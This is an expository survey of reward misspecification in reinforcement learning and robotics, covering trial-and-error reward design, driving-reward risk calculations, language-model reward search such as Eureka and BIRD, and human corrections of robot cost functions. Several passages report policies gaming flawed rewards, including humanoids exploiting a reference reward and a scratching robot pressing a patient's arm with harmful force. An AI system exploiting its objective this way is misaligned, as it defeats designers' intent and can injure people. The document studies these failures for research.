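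Suppose the delivery robot should pass two tables on the same side, with left and right equally acceptable. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first table on the left and right, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. Left-left must earn more than left-right, so L₂ must exceed R₂. But right-right must also earn more than right-left, so R₂ must exceed L₂. No rewards satisfy both conditions. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in a grid, where an agent that knows only its position should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

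The engineer can fix the table problem by adding the robot's first choice of side to its state, so that the reward can depend on it. Recording more of the past soon becomes computationally demanding because the number of possible histories grows so fast. Another option is to keep several scores instead of adding them into one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional reward that characterises it, but gives no algorithm for checking whether a particular reward characterises a given set.

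Some tasks that no reward can express don't matter in practice. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in how they act in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that this is why no reward can separate them, and an engineer would have no reason to try.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the environments, some sets had no matching reward, and such sets became more common as the policies within a set became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to the tasks engineers choose, many of which can be scored with a simple sum of distance, damage and time. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable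 reward or determines that none exists. It needs a complete model of a finite environment and an explicit description of the acceptable behaviour, which engineers rarely have for a robot.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the robot will operate may therefore need to give the robot more information about its surroundings or write a different objective for each environment.

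## Studies of people and language models rewriting objectives by trial and error

Most engineers repair a reward by trial and error. They write one, train a policy on it, watch what the robot does, change the reward and train again, until the behaviour looks right or they run out of time. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Knox and colleagues found the same habit in research on autonomous driving. Researchers behind eight of the 19 papers in their review explained how they had arrived at their rewards. In all eight cases, they had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its terms or weights until the algorithm learned to drive satisfactorily.

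Rewriting an objective by trial and error can fix a robot's behaviour without fixing the objective. For example, banning a delivery robot from the corridor with a vase in it and penalising the robot for breaking vases both make it take another route. An engineer who only watches the robot can't tell which edit will still work after the vase is moved.

Knox and colleagues object to changing the statement of a problem to suit one attempt at solving it, with two exceptions. A designer may tune a shaping reward by trial and error if it stays separate from the true reward. A designer may also change the true reward after watching the robot, if its behaviour has taught them something about what they want. The vase penalty falls under the second exception, and the corridor ban falls under neither.

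### Checking a reward before training on it

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, most of which a designer can do on paper. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Problem to look for | Example from driving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | A bonus for staying near the lane centre | Flaw |
| Ranking that people would reject | Crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked | Flaw |
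| Wrong tolerance for risk | The reward favours driving despite frequent crashes | Flaw |
| Loophole that a policy can learn | Driving in circles earns reward for progress | Flaw |
| Missing attribute | No term covers passenger comfort | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the weights until one algorithm drove well | Warning |
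| Incomplete description | The paper omits the time limit or the length of a time step | Warning |

Eight of the 13 papers with shaped rewards in the review are among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied most closely. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or argued that the shaping was safe, although the theorem on potential-based shaping dates from 1999.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten papers, and seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for destroying the car. On a 1 km route, the crash scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. A safe trip scores 1,003, so the problem arises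 when the car has to choose between driving dangerously and not driving.

The third check measures how much danger a reward accepts. One of the two rewards that passed the second check came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful left turn takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, which gives three totals:

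- A successful turn takes 20 steps and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway takes 10 steps and scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
- Waiting until the 20-second time limit takes 100 steps and scores −1.

Let p be the probability of a successful turn at which the reward is indifferent between going and waiting. Then

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 0.835. The reward therefore favours setting off whenever the chance of a crash is below 16.5%, or about one in six. At that rate the car completes about five turns for every crash, which works out at one crash per 0.11 km.

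The other reward that passed the second check was the strictest of the nine, and it allows a crash about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash about 2,000 times less often. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of around 180,000 instead of 10 to meet even these drivers' standard.

The accepted risk also depends on settings that designers may not think of as part of the reward. Isele and colleagues used a time limit of 60 seconds for intersections with blocked views. With that limit, waiting scores −3, and if the other figures stay the same, the reward favours going whenever the crash risk is below about 35%. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step, so readers could not do this calculation from the other nine papers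 alone.

These figures rest on assumptions about route lengths, speeds and typical driving. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where road safety is the wrong standard. Researchers also have a reason to keep collision penalties small. Early in training, a policy crashes often, so with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalty is then only temporary shaping, and the final policy still has to meet the proper standard.

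A designer still needs to know the proper standard. One suggestion in the review is to express every attribute in money, since governments already put prices on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Other attributes are harder to price. A seemingly reasonable measure of progress, the share of the route covered, gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second taxi.

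### Rewards that fit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues asked whether trial and error fits a reward to the algorithm the designer is using. They call a reward overfit if another reward performs worse under the conditions the designer tuned for but better across a wider range of conditions. These conditions include the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment, and they judge performance by the true metric, which the agent may never see. An overfit reward can therefore still work fairly well elsewhere, as long as another reward works better.

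Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 time steps as possible. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

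Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 such rewards, after discarding those that would obviously make the agent stay by the water, and trained agents on them with different algorithms, learning rates and discount factors. Some rewards that did very well under one setting did badly under another. When they ranked the rewards by true performance, the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated.

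This result partly reflects how different the settings were. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 takes account of rewards many steps away, but with 0.5, a reward six steps away counts for less than 2% of its value, so the food would barely affect what an agent at the water does. Booth and colleagues also added up performance over all of training, so a reward that slowly led to the right behaviour could score worse than one that quickly led to mediocre behaviour. An engineer with plenty of computing time might not mind slower training.

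In a separate user study, 30 experts each chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and tried to train the best agent they could. Of these, 68% overfitted their rewards to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended. The second error is more serious, because a better algorithm would find the wrong policy more reliably.

The experts tended to judge each situation separately and give better situations higher numbers. A learning algorithm adds these numbers up over time, so the behavior that scores highest can be quite different from what the expert intended. Suppose an expert scores the situations in a sensible-looking order, with −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.8 for being only hungry, 0.9 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. If the food and water are six moves apart, an agent that stays at the water and keeps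 drinking earns at least 0.6 per step. An agent that does the task properly eats for about ten steps, walks six steps while hungry and thirsty, drinks, and walks six steps back while hungry. That earns roughly 10 − 6 + 4.8 = 8.8 over 22 steps, or 0.4 per step, so the best-scoring agent stays at the water and remains hungry.

Conversely, a reward that works well can look like a mistake when judged one situation at a time. The best reward that an earlier team found for a version of this task gives 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry, and only 0.5 for being neither.

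The percentages from this study may not carry over to robots, which are far more complex than a grid with four adjustable numbers. The mechanism probably does carry over, because robot designers also judge behaviour from short tests. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial ones. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment, longer training alone made the true reward fall while the proxy kept rising. Moving a robot to a different building also changes the conditions, which is one reason some researchers tune rewards one environment at a time.

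### Scoring a reward by its agreement with people

Comparing two trips can reveal that a reward is flawed, but a designer in the middle of the loop also needs to know whether the latest edit was an improvement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person who knows the task says which trajectory is better in each of many pairs. The reward ranks the same pairs by their total reward, and the score is

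(P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite orders, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete reversal. Without ties, the score is just agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs.

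In a driving example, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving with a 10% chance of crashing then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, whereas a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. Because every pair counts equally, ranking a 10% risk of a crash above staying parked lowers the score no more than reversing a trivial pair would.

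Adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the score, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change it either. A designer therefore can't raise the score with an edit that keeps the same ranking of behaviour.

The score depends on which trajectories the person ranks. With the vase penalty of 20, the delivery robot's written cost ranks routes A, B and C in the same order as the person and scores 1. Including route D, which damages the cable, adds three pairs, all in the wrong order, and the score drops to 0. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, they found that scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. Hungry Thirsty is a small grid, though, and 12 may be too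 few in a building, where there is more room for unexpected problems like the cable.

Eleven practitioners also chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained a better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the alignment scores, and 95% when a plot comparing the rankings was added. They also found the task less demanding with the added information. But the "expert" ranking behind the scores came from the task's own performance measure, so the scores contained much of the answer. The study therefore shows that people can use an accurate ranking well, but not how accurate a human expert's ranking would be.

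In a later study with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the paper's authors acted as the expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs, and participants watched 15 of the pairs. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score after every change. Training a policy between edits would have taken too long, so this feedback replaced the usual step of watching the robot.

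Rewards tuned with the score produced policies that landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for rewards tuned without it (p = 0.042). Participants who had the score reported a workload about 30% lower, but they adjusted their weights only slightly less often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

The groups were very small. The five people without the score averaged 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. If that error describes the variation between participants, one person's reward must have succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never. A second person with such a successful reward would have doubled the group's average.

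Muslimani and colleagues also had an algorithm set the weights. A count of agreements has no slope for an algorithm to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth function of the difference in total reward between the two trajectories. Trained on the same 148 judgements, this version reached a 70% landing rate, compared with 50% for a standard method of learning from preferences, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The simulator's default reward produced a 100% landing rate.

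The smooth version did better at learning a reward for fast driving from pairs of laps in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Its average lap took 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for the standard method. The standard method kept adjusting the reward to correct a few comparisons it could not fit, which cancelled out the influence of the rest. The smooth version largely ignores comparisons that the reward gets badly wrong. This helps when those comparisons are mistakes, but it could do harm if one of them is the only evidence of damage, such as a broken vase.

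### Handing the loop to a language model

People need time to think of edits, so researchers have tried to automate the whole loop. In 2009, Singh and colleagues separated the reward an agent learns from and the score by which the designer judges the result. The design problem is then to choose the reward R that maximises

E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R, F scores that policy, and E is the expected value. Nothing in this formula requires R to describe the task. Any reward that leads this particular training procedure to a high score will do, and if F is itself a proxy, the loop optimises a proxy. Singh and colleagues searched for R by trying every candidate in a limited set.

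Language models made it practical to search over whole programs. The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A language model reads the task description and the environment's source code and writes a batch of reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
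3. The system keeps the reward whose policy achieved the best task score.
4. It summarises how each term of that reward changed during training and asks the model for improved versions.

In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, the policies trained with the first batch of eight reward functions had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

Later systems changed individual steps. CARD checks each new reward against stored trajectories and skips training if the reward ranks failures above successes. REvolve keeps several groups of rewards and combines their members instead of improving only the best one. RDA uses a vision-language model to rate images of the robot at work, so it needs no task score. Each paper tested its changes with different software and tasks, so it was hard to tell which changes helped.

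In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a team from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of Edinburgh rebuilt 14 methods in a common framework called BIRD and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search had five rounds of eight rewards, except that CARD trained only one policy per round. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did best on the two humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest by more than the margin of error.

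The team also switched 30 design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model summarised feedback;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- showing the model four turns of history.

Most of the other 26 had small or uncertain effects, including several that the team had proposed. Even the four need some caution, because 95% confidence intervals would be expected to make about one of the 30 choices look helpful even if none had any real effect. An engineer who has no reliable measure of success also cannot rank by task success.

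Starting from RDA, the team tried 24 configurations on four manipulation tasks and developed a method that selects rewards without using the benchmark score. A second version is identical except that it selects rewards using the benchmark's own reward. The two versions ranked first and second overall, even when the team excluded every task used in development. This is evidence against one kind of overfitting, since the method for designing rewards worked on new tasks. It is weaker evidence that the individual rewards would work with another algorithm or in another environment.

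### Repairing the objective or fitting it to the test

If revision were repairing the rewards, one might expect them to become better descriptions of the task. The BIRD team measured the distance between the best reward in each round and the benchmark's reference reward, which the language model never saw. The measure ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means the two rewards have the same best policies, while unrelated rewards score about 0.7.

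On ten manipulation tasks, the rewards from four methods started at a distance of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, so the language model's first attempts were fairly close. After five rounds, the distance had fallen significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task, risen significantly in ten, and not changed significantly in the rest. A smaller distance also did not predict a better benchmark score.

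This fits the formula E[F(A(R))], under which a reward only has to train well. It doesn't prove that the rewards got worse, because the reference rewards are also hand-written proxies. The team thinks later rounds mostly adjusted weights instead of changing a reward's structure, much as the human designers in Knox and colleagues' review did.

On many tasks, feedback mattered less than having several attempts. In one experiment, Eureka wrote 16 reward functions, either all at once or over several rounds. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, a single round without feedback did worst, so revision helped where the first attempts had not solved the task. On the seven, the improvement seems to have come from picking the best of many candidates, which is only as reliable as the score used to pick them.

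To see what the scores rewarded, two people watched 257 clips of trained robots. They rated whether the robot had completed the task and how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. Both raters were authors of the paper and knew the purpose of the study, but they did not know which method had produced each clip. The table shows the correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that both put the clips in the same order.

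| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (manipulation) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple control) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The overall averages are almost identical only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the care tasks, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark, probably because the video often did not show whether the tool was touching the patient. In those cases the benchmark score may be more reliable. In the humanoid tasks, the benchmark score rewarded staying upright and moving forwards, but the raters did not consider the result walking or crawling.

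Of the 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the reference reward itself is flawed, and the problem is not only that reinforcement learning found strange policies. Most of the methods had used the reference reward to choose between candidate rewards, so they were searching for rewards that trained a robot to exploit it.

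The nine policies do not show that higher scores made the behaviour less natural. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids, 70 were the lowest possible, so the low-scoring robots moved strangely too. An odd gait may also be acceptable, since a warehouse owner might not care whether a robot hops backwards if it delivers the goods safely.

The scratching robot is a clearer failure. Its task was to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm, and it scored well on the reference reward. But at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward included terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward in the same simulator, meant to represent human preferences, but the search had not used that score to choose between rewards.

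In its discussion, the paper predicts that stronger methods will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The experiments don't test this, because the team did not systematically vary the model that wrote the rewards. Adding naturalness would also be difficult because the two raters agreed less about it (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83).

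On the clips with the highest benchmark scores, the model's completion ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that replaces human raters with such a model therefore gets less reliable ratings as its policies improve, just when it needs to distinguish a good policy from a slightly better one.

The team also found mistakes outside the rewards. The model had been rating clips in which the camera could not see the relevant part of the task, and some task descriptions were inaccurate. More rounds of revision would have fitted the rewards to these errors. People noticed the bad camera views when they watched the clips, and the team rendered those clips again.

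## Robot experiments in which people correct the cost function

An engineer who repairs a reward by trial and error usually has to train a new policy after each edit, but a planner that recalculates the robot's motion many times a second can use a new cost function immediately. A person can therefore watch a robot and correct its objective before it finishes the task. In most experiments of this kind, people have made corrections in words or by pushing the robot's arm. Software then has to turn each correction into a change to the cost function, which the person never sees.

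### Turning a sentence into a cost

Sharma and colleagues built a system that accepts corrections such as "go to the left of the bleach". It works in four steps:

1. Neural networks take in the sentence, a picture of the scene from above and the gripper's position in the picture.
2. They produce a cost map, which gives every position in the picture a number, and a mask, which marks every position with a 1 or a 0.
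3. The system combines the map with the mask and adds the result to the planner's existing cost.
4. The planner, which has been running all along, searches for the best motion under the new total.

The networks learned from examples in 100 simulated scenes, each containing two of four grocery items. For a destination such as the left of the bleach, the researchers took a path that reached it and gave each position on the path a cost equal to the remaining distance along the path. Positions off the path got a fixed high cost. The cost falls at every step along the path, even when going round a box takes the robot farther from the destination in a straight line. For an instruction to stay away from the bleach, the cost at each position was the negative of its distance from the middle of the bottle, so positions near the bottle had the highest cost. A separate map covered speed.

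The mask determines how long a correction lasts. If it is 1 everywhere, the system treats the sentence as a constraint and keeps it in force while the robot continues its task. Constraints can be combined, so a person can ask the robot to slow down and then to avoid the bottle. If the mask picks out a path, the system treats the sentence as a sub-goal, which replaces the task cost only until the robot has nearly reached it. With the wrong mask, the system could therefore treat a lasting warning as a sub-goal and stop applying it too soon.

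The size of the added cost matters too. Suppose the task cost is 1 for every metre between the gripper and its goal, and the avoidance cost is −k for every metre between the gripper and a glass. If the gripper moves a metre past the goal, directly away from the glass, the task cost rises by 1 and the avoidance cost falls by k. The arm therefore stops at the goal if k is below 1 and keeps going if k is above 1. Someone who tells the robot to stay away from the glass doesn't choose k. Sharma and colleagues rescale all their cost maps to run from 0 to 255, so their software largely determines it.

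### What the spoken corrections fixed

The main test used the 6.4% of simulated tasks on which the planner had failed. After one sentence from a person, the planner solved 81% of them, and after a second sentence it solved 93%. Success across all the tasks rose from 94% to 98% with one sentence and 99% with two.

In these tasks, the robot already had the exact coordinates of the right destination but failed because it was stuck in a local minimum. The results are good evidence that a person can get a planner out of a local minimum with a sentence, but much weaker evidence that a person can repair a misspecified objective this way.

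Sharma and colleagues attribute the robot's getting stuck to straight-line distance being a poor proxy, but the correction does not repair the distance term. The system restores the term unchanged after the sub-goal, so a robot that later started from the same place would get stuck again.

Another test measured how well the networks interpreted each kind of instruction. The planner had no coordinates and relied on the sentence alone, in scenes that the ordinary planner could solve. A dash means Sharma and colleagues give no figure.

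| Instruction | All paths | Short paths | Long paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go faster or slower | 100% | – | – |
| Move in a given direction | 100% | 100% | – |
| Stay away from an object | 95% | – | – |
| Go above an object | 77% | 86% | 40% |
| Go in front of an object | 76% | 83% | – |
| Go below an object | 66% | 70% | 46% |
| Go to the right of an object | 49% | 92% | 17% |
| Go to the left of an object | 45% | 82% | 12% |
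| Go behind an object | 20% | 17% | 18% |

Long paths were hard because the network had to draw an unbroken route through the picture, and most failures came from a gap in the route or a few wrong pixels. Avoiding a bottle doesn't require drawing a route. It is also easy when the robot has no other destination, so the 95% does not show how well the planner balances a warning to stay away from the bottle against a task that takes the robot near it.

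On a real arm, the system followed 17 of 20 instructions with unfamiliar wording. It handled references to only four of ten kinds of object missing from its training data: cups, a plate, a fork and a ketchup bottle. It failed with a screwdriver, a candle, a book, a banana, a pepper can and a pen. When a scene contained two objects of the same type, the network drew a path to each.

The example closest to a wrong objective is a demonstration for which Sharma and colleagues gave no success rate. An arm placing an object in a mug passed dangerously close to some glass containers. After a person told it to "go through the bottom of spam", meaning a can of Spam on the table, it kept a safe distance from the glass. The original cost did little to keep the arm away from the glass because the researchers had switched off collision checks on the real robot for everything except the table.

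The person worked out a safe route and described it in a sentence that did not mention glass. Under the system's rules, this instruction counts as a sub-goal, so once the arm had passed the can, its cost function would again contain nothing about glass. An instruction to stay away from the glass would have lasted longer, provided that the network recognised the containers.

### Corrections by touch

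Robot arms that work near people often use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if springs attached it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the path when they let go. If the path is wrong, the person has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, which includes work they first published in 2017 and 2018, argue that a deliberate push is evidence that the robot's objective is wrong. Their method turns the push into new weights:

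1. The robot plans the best path under its current weights. Call this path ξ_r.
2. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed. The bent path, ξ_h, is its estimate of what the person wanted.
3. It adds up every feature along both paths and changes the weights according to the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

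In terms of reward, the rule for changing the weights is

w_new = w_old + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

where Φ lists the feature totals for a path and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. For a cost function the plus sign becomes a minus.

Suppose the coffee-carrying arm moves too high above the table, and its cost function has a weight of 0 on height. Its planned path has a height score of 0.6, and a downward push lowers the score to 0.4. With α = 5, the weight on height rises by 5 × 0.2, from 0 to 1. The cost function now penalizes height for the rest of the journey, including over any other table the arm crosses.

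The rule follows from two assumptions. One is that the person prefers the bent path to the planned one, so the right weights should give it a higher reward. The other is that the original weights w₀ were not wildly wrong. The robot therefore looks for the weights w that maximise

Σ [w · Φ(ξ_h) − w · Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖w − w₀‖² ÷ 2α

where the sum runs over all the pushes so far. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the update rule. A fuller calculation would keep track of every possible set of weights and how likely each one is, but that is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is still holding it.

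Losey and colleagues also simulated a simpler robot that adopted the path bent by a person's push as its new plan but did not change its cost-function weights. Each push changed only part of the route, so someone who wanted the cup kept away from a laptop had to keep correcting the robot. The robot that changed its weights avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections.

Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, then tested the method on a real arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, with a different fault in each: tilting the cup, carrying it too high, or moving it over a laptop. The participants saw the correct motion beforehand and had to push the arm until it moved that way. They did each task twice with a learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control.

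With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's motion was closer to the correct one (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted higher than that of impedance control (5.1 compared with 1.7), but they did not find it more predictable (4.7 compared with 4.9). One participant said the robot seemed to switch into another mode after a hard enough push.

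These conditions were favourable because only one weight was wrong in each task, and the robot already had the feature for that weight. The researchers also chose the correct motion themselves, so the study measures how easily people can convey an objective, not whether they can work out what they want while a robot is moving.

Real pushes are imprecise, so someone who pulls the coffee down towards the table may also tip the mug. Suppose the push lowers the height score by 0.2 and raises the tilt score by 0.05. With α = 5, the rule raises the weight on height by 1, as intended, but also lowers the weight on tilt by 0.25, so the arm does less to keep the mug upright. Losey and colleagues therefore tried changing only the weight of the feature that had changed most, which here is height.

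Twelve people compared the two rules on the same arm. When both the height and tilt weights were wrong, updating one weight at a time led to better final weights, and the path the arm would have planned with them was closer to the ideal. When only the height weight was wrong, this rule preserved the cup's angle better but learned the right height less well. Across both tasks, it moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt less need to undo their own corrections. They knew which rule they were working with, which may have influenced their ratings.

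The choice of rule did not significantly affect how long or how hard people pushed, or the overall quality of the motion the arm carried out. People were already correcting that motion by hand, so better weights matter more for what the robot does after the person lets go.

### When the right feature is missing

The update rule can change only the weights of features that the robot already has. Suppose the coffee-carrying arm measures tilt and distance from people, but not height. A person sitting beside it pulls the mug down towards the table and slightly towards themselves. The robot can't measure the change in height, but it records that the mug is closer to the person. It therefore learns to carry hot coffee closer to people, and more corrections of the same kind make the mistake worse.

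Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot should estimate how well it can explain a push before it learns from it. They model the person as someone who usually chooses pushes with a low cost. For a finite list of possible pushes, the probability of push u is

P(u | w, β) = e^(−βC_w(u)) ÷ Σ e^(−βC_w(u′))

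where C_w(u) is the cost of the result under the weights w, and the sum covers every push u′ on the list. If β is large, the person nearly always picks the best push for those weights. If β is 0, they push at random. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the weights.

Suppose a person can push the arm in four directions. Under every set of weights the robot considers, one direction has a cost of 0 and the other three, always including down, have a cost of 2. The person pushes down. Whichever weights are right, the probability of this push is 1.7% with β = 2 and 25% with β = 0, so the push favours β = 0 by about 14 to 1. At β = 0 every set of weights makes the push equally likely, so the robot has no reason to change its weights and learns very little from the push.

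Low confidence can have other causes, since a clumsy push also looks random. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite error, in which a robot finds a fairly good explanation for a push among the features it has, even though the person meant something else. The coffee arm makes this error when it infers that the person wants the mug nearer. Giving the robot more features makes such accidental explanations more common, and it may then need many varied corrections to detect that no single set of weights fits them all. The experiments covered only motion planning with a few features.

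A robot that notices when its features cannot explain a person's correction can avoid learning some false lessons, but noticing does not fix the original mistake, such as holding a mug too high. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes a robot that asks for help in this situation.

The person then supplies feature traces, which are short movements along which the missing feature steadily rises or falls. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, someone might hold the gripper over the laptop and slowly move it away. The robot uses a few of these traces to learn a function that calculates the new feature from the robot's raw state. It can then weight the new feature like any other.

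In the experiments of *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people taught the robot good features by guiding its arm, and they found the procedure intuitive. But the resulting trace shows only where the arm went, so drawing the gripper away from a wine glass might teach the robot to avoid glass, tall objects or that corner of the table. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) builds on the same method but also lets people correct the robot by moving things in the scene, so someone could move the glass instead of the arm.

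Words can name the missing feature directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces a system called FLEX, in which a language model edits the list of features and the robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. If someone carrying out a coffee task with the robot says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can make three edits:

- add a feature for distance from the laptop;
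- widen it to cover all electronic devices;
- remove a feature that it judges irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

In small simulated grid worlds, the researchers scored each method from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. When a task needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that started from a long list and removed features scored 0.83. Asking the same language model for a complete new list of features in one go scored 0.78. This last method was inconsistent, scoring 0.99 on one kind of task but 0.64 on the simplest, which needed only one new feature.

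Twelve people typed corrections for a simulated arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX above the method that only adds features for task performance, for understanding their intentions and for avoiding unintended consequences. FLEX's advantage over the method that only removes features was significant only for understanding intentions. The researchers also combined the participants' sentences with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. Nobody corrected the real arm while it was moving.

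FLEX can't use a verbal correction to change how much a feature matters. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature, and only new demonstrations can raise its weight. Removing features is also risky. A complaint about a laptop is poor evidence that a bowl doesn't matter, because people rarely mention what a robot already does well. The bowl was irrelevant by design in these experiments, but in someone's kitchen it might be an heirloom, and the paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense is unreliable for personal preferences.

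All these methods assume that the person is right. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) points out that systems that let people correct robots in language usually make this assumption, and proposes treating a correction as a hypothesis until observations confirm or contradict it. If someone says the mug is empty, a robot could check before it stops keeping the mug upright. The proposal is for agents in text-based environments and covers claims about facts and procedures. A robot can't check a preference this way, because looking at a laptop will not reveal how much its owner cares about it.

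### Language models that edit a planner's costs

Sharma and colleagues had to train their own networks, which worked well for four objects. More recent systems write the costs with large language models and vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. These systems use the models to change the objective of a planner that is ready to run, whereas some others use language models to write rewards for training a policy.

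*OopsieRecover* (2026) relies on a person to notice the fault. When someone steers a robot away from a mistake, the system stores the correction as a cost over named objects instead of as a path. If a mug hits a coffee machine on its way to the tray, for example, the stored cost penalizes moving the mug too close to the machine. A gate determines when the correction applies, and another term keeps the robot working on its task. Because the cost refers to the mug and the machine by name, the robot can still use it after someone has moved them. In the glass demonstration, by contrast, the correction depended on the position of the can of Spam.

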